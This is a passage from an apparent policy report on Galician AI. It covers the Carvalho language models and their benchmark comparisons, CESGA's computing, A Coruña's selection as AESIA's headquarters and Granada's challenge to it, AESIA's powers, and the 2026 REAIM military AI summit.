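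Proxecto Nós also has a conversational model from 2025, *Carvalho-Salamandra-Instruct*. It has 7 billion parameters and follows instructions in Galician, Portuguese, Spanish, English and Catalan. Its developers call it preliminary. They report that it handles Galician better than Salamandra, the model it builds on, but they cite only internal tests, and the model card gives no scores.

### How they compare with larger models

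The best recent comparison of other models in Galician is *Merge and Conquer* (2026), from the Basque Country. Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues trained copies of Llama and of Qwen, a Chinese open model, on text from CorpusNÓS. They then averaged each copy's parameters with those of the model's ordinary chat version, hoping to combine the copy's Galician with the chat version's conversational skill.

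| Model | Average on Galician tests | Instructions followed in Galician |
|---|---|---|
| Salamandra 7B | 53.6% | 35.1% |
| ALIA 40B | 65.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with added Galician | 63.9% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.4% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3 14B with added Galician | 66.3% | 65.8% |

The adapted Qwen slightly outscored ALIA 40B, the Spanish programme's model, despite being about a third of the size. Adapting Qwen somewhat weakened its ability to follow instructions, but a different way of combining the parameters avoided this loss in a smaller Qwen. Salamandra 7B, the starting point for Carvalho-Salamandra-Instruct, came last in both columns. Choosing Salamandra fits the Spanish programme, but Qwen might have given the team a better chatbot.

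That comparison did not include Carballo, Carvalho or the large commercial models. The closest evidence on commercial models is for European Portuguese. In *ALBA* (2026), a test of Portuguese language and culture, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were clearly ahead of open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. AMALIA, a model specialised in European Portuguese, was the best of the fully open models and beat a larger Google model on vocabulary and culturally specific meanings. Like AMALIA, Carvalho is probably behind the commercial models overall but competitive with open models of its size on local language, though nobody has shown this for Galician.

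Proxecto Nós is now working on that gap. On 30 September 2026 it presented Arena Nós, a tool for evaluating Galician in large AI models, at a Google event in the European Parliament. The tool tests the models on Galician culture and on how well they produce Galician text and speech (Praza Pública's *O Proxecto Nós presenta unha ferramenta para avaliar o galego na IA* (2026)). The team also showed initial results, according to GCiencia's *Galicia presenta no Parlamento Europeo unha ferramenta pioneira* (2026). Arena Nós would be most useful if it ranked Carvalho alongside the commercial models and used outside reviewers who didn't know which model wrote each answer.

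### What a small open model is good for

A weaker model can still be useful. With 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, Llama-Carvalho takes up about 16 gigabytes, so it fits on a single professional graphics processor (GPU). A hospital or town council could run it on its own machine without sending personal data to an outside company. Developers can also retrain it for a specific task, and no supplier can withdraw or change their copy.

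Qwen and Llama offer most of these advantages too. The case for Carvalho therefore depends on how well it writes Galician and on its open training data, which outsiders can inspect. If general open models keep improving, the corpus and the tests may prove more valuable than any particular Carvalho model, because developers can reuse them with each new model, as the Basque team did with CorpusNÓS.

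Outside users of the models themselves are harder to find. CiTIUS hoped that companies would build chatbots, translators and proofreading tools on Carballo. The model card for Nos-PT's *Llama-Carvalho-PT-GL* shows 1,522 downloads in a month, and the card for Carvalho-Salamandra-Instruct shows 169. Downloads are weak evidence of use, since one developer may download a model many times and never use it in a product. The clearest examples of reuse are two translation add-ons, one from English (*Llama-Carvalho-PT-GL_3.6M*) and one from Spanish (*Llama-Carvalho-PT-GL_300k*), but both come from Proxecto Nós itself. A named public service or company that relies on Carvalho every day would be much stronger evidence.

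### The computers at CESGA

Law 2/2025 requires the Xunta to support access to public supercomputing. One use of such computing is training language models. CESGA, the Galician Supercomputing Centre in Santiago, trained several of the Galician models, but not all.

| Model | Where it trained | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Carballo 1.3B | CESGA | Nvidia A100 |
| Carvalho 1.3B | CESGA | Nvidia A100, on 4 nodes |
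| Llama 3.1 version with almost 16 billion tokens | CESGA | 10 Nvidia A100 |
| Carvalho 8B, Galician | CESGA | 8 Nvidia A100 |
| Llama-Carvalho-PT-GL | MareNostrum 5, Barcelona | 20 Nvidia H100 |
| Carvalho 8B, Portuguese | University of Évora | Not stated |
| Carvalho-Salamandra-Instruct | CESGA | 4 Nvidia A100, for 2 days |

The researchers split the work between centres because computing power and scheduling were limited, so their best-known model was trained on a machine in Barcelona. Carvalho-Salamandra-Instruct needed only four GPUs for two days. The Instituto da Lingua Galega's *Modelos generativos para o galego* puts CESGA's total at more than 140 GPUs, so the centre can easily handle this kind of adaptation. Training a large model from scratch would take much more computing power.

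CESGA's main supercomputer is FinisTerrae III, which serves many fields of science as well as AI. Its planned successor, FinisTerrae IV, should reach about 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations per second. More GPUs would let the Galician team train larger models and repeat experiments, for example to settle whether Portuguese helps, but good Galician text would still be in short supply.

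The centre's quantum computer, QMIO, has 32 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) and lets researchers test quantum algorithms and ways of linking quantum and ordinary computers. CESGA also ordered two machines from the Finnish manufacturer IQM, due by June 2026, one with 54 qubits for research and one with 5 that suits teaching. Carballo and Carvalho are trained on GPUs, not quantum computers, so spending on these machines shouldn't count as support for Galician language models.

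CESGA also leads 1HealthAI, a European AI factory that EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, selected in October 2025. AI factories are centres that give companies and researchers computing power and expert help. 1HealthAI specialises in health, including the links between human, animal and environmental health. Its work could overlap with Proxecto Nós where doctors need tools that understand Galician, but language models are not its main purpose.

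## Hosting Spain's AI supervisor and a military AI summit in A Coruña

The 2022 state budget set aside €5 million to launch AESIA, the central government's AI supervisor, according to ESMARTCITY (2022). A Coruña, a port city of about 250,000 people, competed to host the agency and provides its building.

### How A Coruña won the agency

The central government wanted to base more state bodies outside Madrid. In March 2022 it adopted a decree that lets towns compete for the headquarters of new bodies, and AESIA was the first to go through the process. The government argued that public institutions create jobs wherever they are located, and that people outside the capital should be able to work in them (Ministerio de Política Territorial, *El Gobierno acuerda la sede de la Agencia Espacial Española en Sevilla*, 2022).

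Sixteen towns and cities applied, including Barcelona, Zaragoza and, in Galicia, both A Coruña and Ourense. BOE's *Orden PCM/1203/2022, de 5 de diciembre* (2022) sets out how the government judged them. The criteria were worth 87 points:

| Criteria | Points |
|---|---|
| The area's transport, universities, companies and research | 48 |
| The bidder's commitments and the region's support | 18 |
| General aims, such as reducing unemployment and depopulation | 12 |
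| The building and its equipment | 9 |

Officials at the economy and digital ministry scored each item 0 if the bid didn't mention it, 1 for a claim without data, 2 for meeting the criterion and 3 for excellence. A Coruña, Alicante and Granada reached the top band, which started at 69.6 points. A commission of nine ministers and a secretary of state then unanimously recommended A Coruña, and the cabinet approved the choice the same day, 5 December 2022. The commission's vote was hardly an independent check, because its ministers also sat in the cabinet.

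The city council had approved the bid unanimously on 21 October, according to Concello da Coruña's *Extracto do Pleno extraordinario e urxente do 21.10.2022* (2022). Three Galician cities were preparing bids, and the rules called for a region with several candidates to name its favourite. In the council debate, the Socialist city government's spokesman complained that the Xunta had avoided committing itself (minutes in Concello da Coruña's *Sesión extraordinaria e urxente do Excelentísimo Concello Pleno*, 2022). The Xunta backed A Coruña on 3 November, a few days before the deadline.

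That endorsement was worth at most three points. Galicia's earlier AI policy also helped, because the evaluators credited the city with the 2021 strategy and the galicIA network. They also noted the University of A Coruña's 74 AI projects since 2012, its joint AI degree with Galicia's other two public universities, and the language-technology researchers in A Coruña and Santiago.

The city offered a building of 1,961 square metres, almost five times the minimum. It also offered benefits to staff who moved there, including up to €2,200 per family for dental care, up to €500 towards rent, up to €500 per child for nursery school, and Galician classes.

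### Granada's objections

Granada's council and university each challenged the choice of A Coruña to host AESIA in the Supreme Court, according to BOE (2023). The court ruled against Granada, and the city's mayor called the ruling "unjust", according to Ahora Granada's *La alcaldesa de Granada califica la sentencia del Supremo sobre la Aesia*. The provincial and regional governments called the choice partisan.

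The two bids were close in several respects:

| | A Coruña | Granada |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 1,961 m² | 1,074 m² |
| Set-up costs | No commitment | Up to €1.3 million |
| Technology companies | 731 | 874 |
| Jobs in those companies | 5,507 | 5,700 |
| Extra jobs forecast from hosting AESIA | Over 1,300 | 9,800 |

Granada has some grounds for complaint about the evaluation. A Coruña's bid did not promise to cover set-up costs and should have scored 0 on that item, yet the evaluators rated its commitments as excellent overall. They also rated the city highly on unemployment, although its rate was below the national average and the bid included no data showing that the agency would reduce it. The ministers' commission corrected this by giving A Coruña a lower unemployment mark than other bids.

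It is hard to tell whether such points would have changed the result, because the evaluation describes the bids of A Coruña and Granada in words rather than scores. A points table hosted by El Independiente de Granada, a local news outlet, gives A Coruña 11.8 points to Granada's 12 for general aims, and 9 to Granada's 7 for the building and equipment. But the table may be someone's reconstruction, because it includes a mark of 2.8 and the ministry's scale uses whole numbers.

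The government's best argument for A Coruña was regional balance. Galicia had fewer state bodies than its population would justify, and its average income per person was €11,453, compared with €12,269 across Spain. Seville won the Spanish Space Agency on the same day, so choosing Granada would have given Andalusia both agencies.

### From remote work to La Terraza

AESIA's statute dates from August 2023, and a staff notice in BOE (2025) shows that the agency employs civil servants under it. In June 2024 the digital minister and the mayor of A Coruña signed an agreement on La Terraza, a landmark building in the city centre. The city lends the building free for four years and pays for the main building works, while AESIA pays for utilities and fitting out the offices, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2024).

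Spanish law normally limits agreements between public bodies to four years, with a possible extension of up to four more, so a short term is normal even for a permanent headquarters. Renewal will be better evidence of the city's commitment than the length of the initial term.

AESIA's staff initially worked from home. In February 2025 they moved into temporary offices on the first floor of the Casa de Veeduría (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *The AESIA begins its on-site activity in the city of A Coruña*, 2025). By September 2026 the agency had its headquarters in La Terraza, where it received officials from Poland and Lithuania (Código Cero, *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania*, 2026).

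Recruitment has also been slow. AESIA opened a competition for 19 permanent posts in March 2025, and a year later the selection panel was still publishing provisional scores for candidates' qualifications (AESIA, *Valoración provisional de la primera fase de concurso*, 2026). In June 2026 the agency asked candidates who had passed for more than one permanent post to rank their choices (AESIA notice, 2026).

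### What AESIA can do

AESIA has had full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to €35 million, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026). That is the EU AI Act's ceiling for prohibited practices, although for large companies the limit can rise to 7% of worldwide turnover. The Act sets the maximum fines but leaves the penalty rules to each country, so a fine from AESIA also needs a basis in Spanish law.

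Much of the agency's public work in autumn 2026 was advisory. The Polish and Lithuanian officials came to learn how Spain applies the Act, as part of an EU project chosen from more than 300 proposals. In October AESIA's director, Alberto Gago, promised to help companies adopt AI and argued that regulation should give them a competitive advantage (Código Cero's *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor* (2026)). In November the agency held a public session in the Galician city of Lugo to explain basic concepts and hear people's concerns, according to La Voz de Galicia's *La Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial se acerca a Lugo* (2026).

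Advice is useful, especially for small companies that can't afford specialist lawyers, but it doesn't show how AESIA would treat a company that broke the rules. A published fine, an order to withdraw a system, or a reasoned decision to close a case would be much better evidence.

The agency's independence is another concern. Its president is the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and most members of its governing council represent ministries. The EU AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially. AESIA would be in an awkward position if it had to investigate one of the government's own AI projects, such as ALIA, though its structure doesn't prove that ministers interfere.

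The Xunta has no seat on the council. Article 37 of Law 2/2025 sets a general duty to cooperate with AESIA, but the Xunta isn't a party to the headquarters agreement, which is between two ministries, AESIA and the city council, according to Concello da Coruña (2024). Closer cooperation would be useful if a Galician department used a high-risk system, because Amtega would approve the project under Galician law while AESIA checked compliance with EU law. A written protocol could settle how the two agencies share technical documents and handle complaints.

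### The summit on military AI

The EU AI Act doesn't cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so military AI is outside AESIA's work under the Act. Separately, Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague in 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024.

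The A Coruña summit produced Pathways to Action, a non-binding document. It calls on states to keep humans responsible for AI-powered weapons, maintain clear chains of command, assess risks, test systems thoroughly and train the people who use them. It also encourages governments to share information about their national oversight where security allows.

| Summit | Document | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
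|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

Endorsement counts for A Coruña vary because governments could endorse the document after the summit. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 (41%) had endorsed it by the close. The total reached about 40 by late February, and the Spanish foreign ministry's later list has 45 countries. That list may include countries that did not attend, so the 45 should not be treated as a share of the 85. The later total is still about a quarter below the totals at the earlier summits.

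Delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign. Some governments were also uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies than before. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister at the time, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind rivals that don't accept them. These explanations fit the general drop in support, but they don't establish why the United States and China didn't sign. China had declined to endorse the Seoul document even before the latest transatlantic tensions.

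Critics had the opposite objection, that the text left out experts' recommendations. A more demanding document would have given willing governments more useful guidance, but even fewer governments would probably have endorsed it. The number of endorsements is therefore a poor measure of whether the summit worked. A better measure is whether the countries that endorsed the text later adopted new testing rules, changed how they train personnel or published how they oversee military AI.

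### What hosting has brought to Galicia

A Coruña's bid for AESIA forecast more than 1,300 jobs, €90 million in investment and funding, 150 research projects and eight patents. The evaluators noted that the bid lacked a detailed analysis of the agency's likely impact. The competition required initial space for only 40 employees, so the forecast implied more than 32 jobs for each employee. Granada's forecast was even less plausible, at 245 jobs per employee.

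The documented results are much smaller. AESIA has brought some state jobs to the city, and the 19 permanent posts should add to them or make existing jobs more secure. But a job at AESIA benefits Galicia only if the employee works in the region, and some staff might work remotely from Madrid. AESIA could settle this by publishing how many employees work mainly in A Coruña and how many it recruited locally.

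The agency also has ties with the University of A Coruña, whose researchers belong to AESIA's ideas laboratory, a group that studies the likely effects of AI. In September 2026 Gago met the university's rector to discuss joint work on AI literacy, specialist training and safe use, according to Universidade da Coruña's *A UDC e a AESIA preparan proxectos comúns* (2026). These projects were still in preparation nearly four years after the city won the bid to host the agency. Gago said the university had played a vital part in bringing the agency to the city.

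Hosting AESIA gives Galician researchers and companies easier access to its staff, but it doesn't give the Xunta formal influence over its decisions. The summit probably brought A Coruña some international publicity and two days of business for its hotels. REAIM has met in a different country each time, so the city has little reason to expect lasting jobs from it.

Researchers could look for AESIA's wider effects by comparing A Coruña with fellow finalists Alicante and Granada, which also reached the top band in 2022. They could measure how technology jobs, AI companies and research funding have changed in each city since then. The comparison would be rough, because a single large employer could change the result in any of the three. But if A Coruña hasn't grown faster than the other two, the agency has probably had little effect on the local economy beyond its own jobs.
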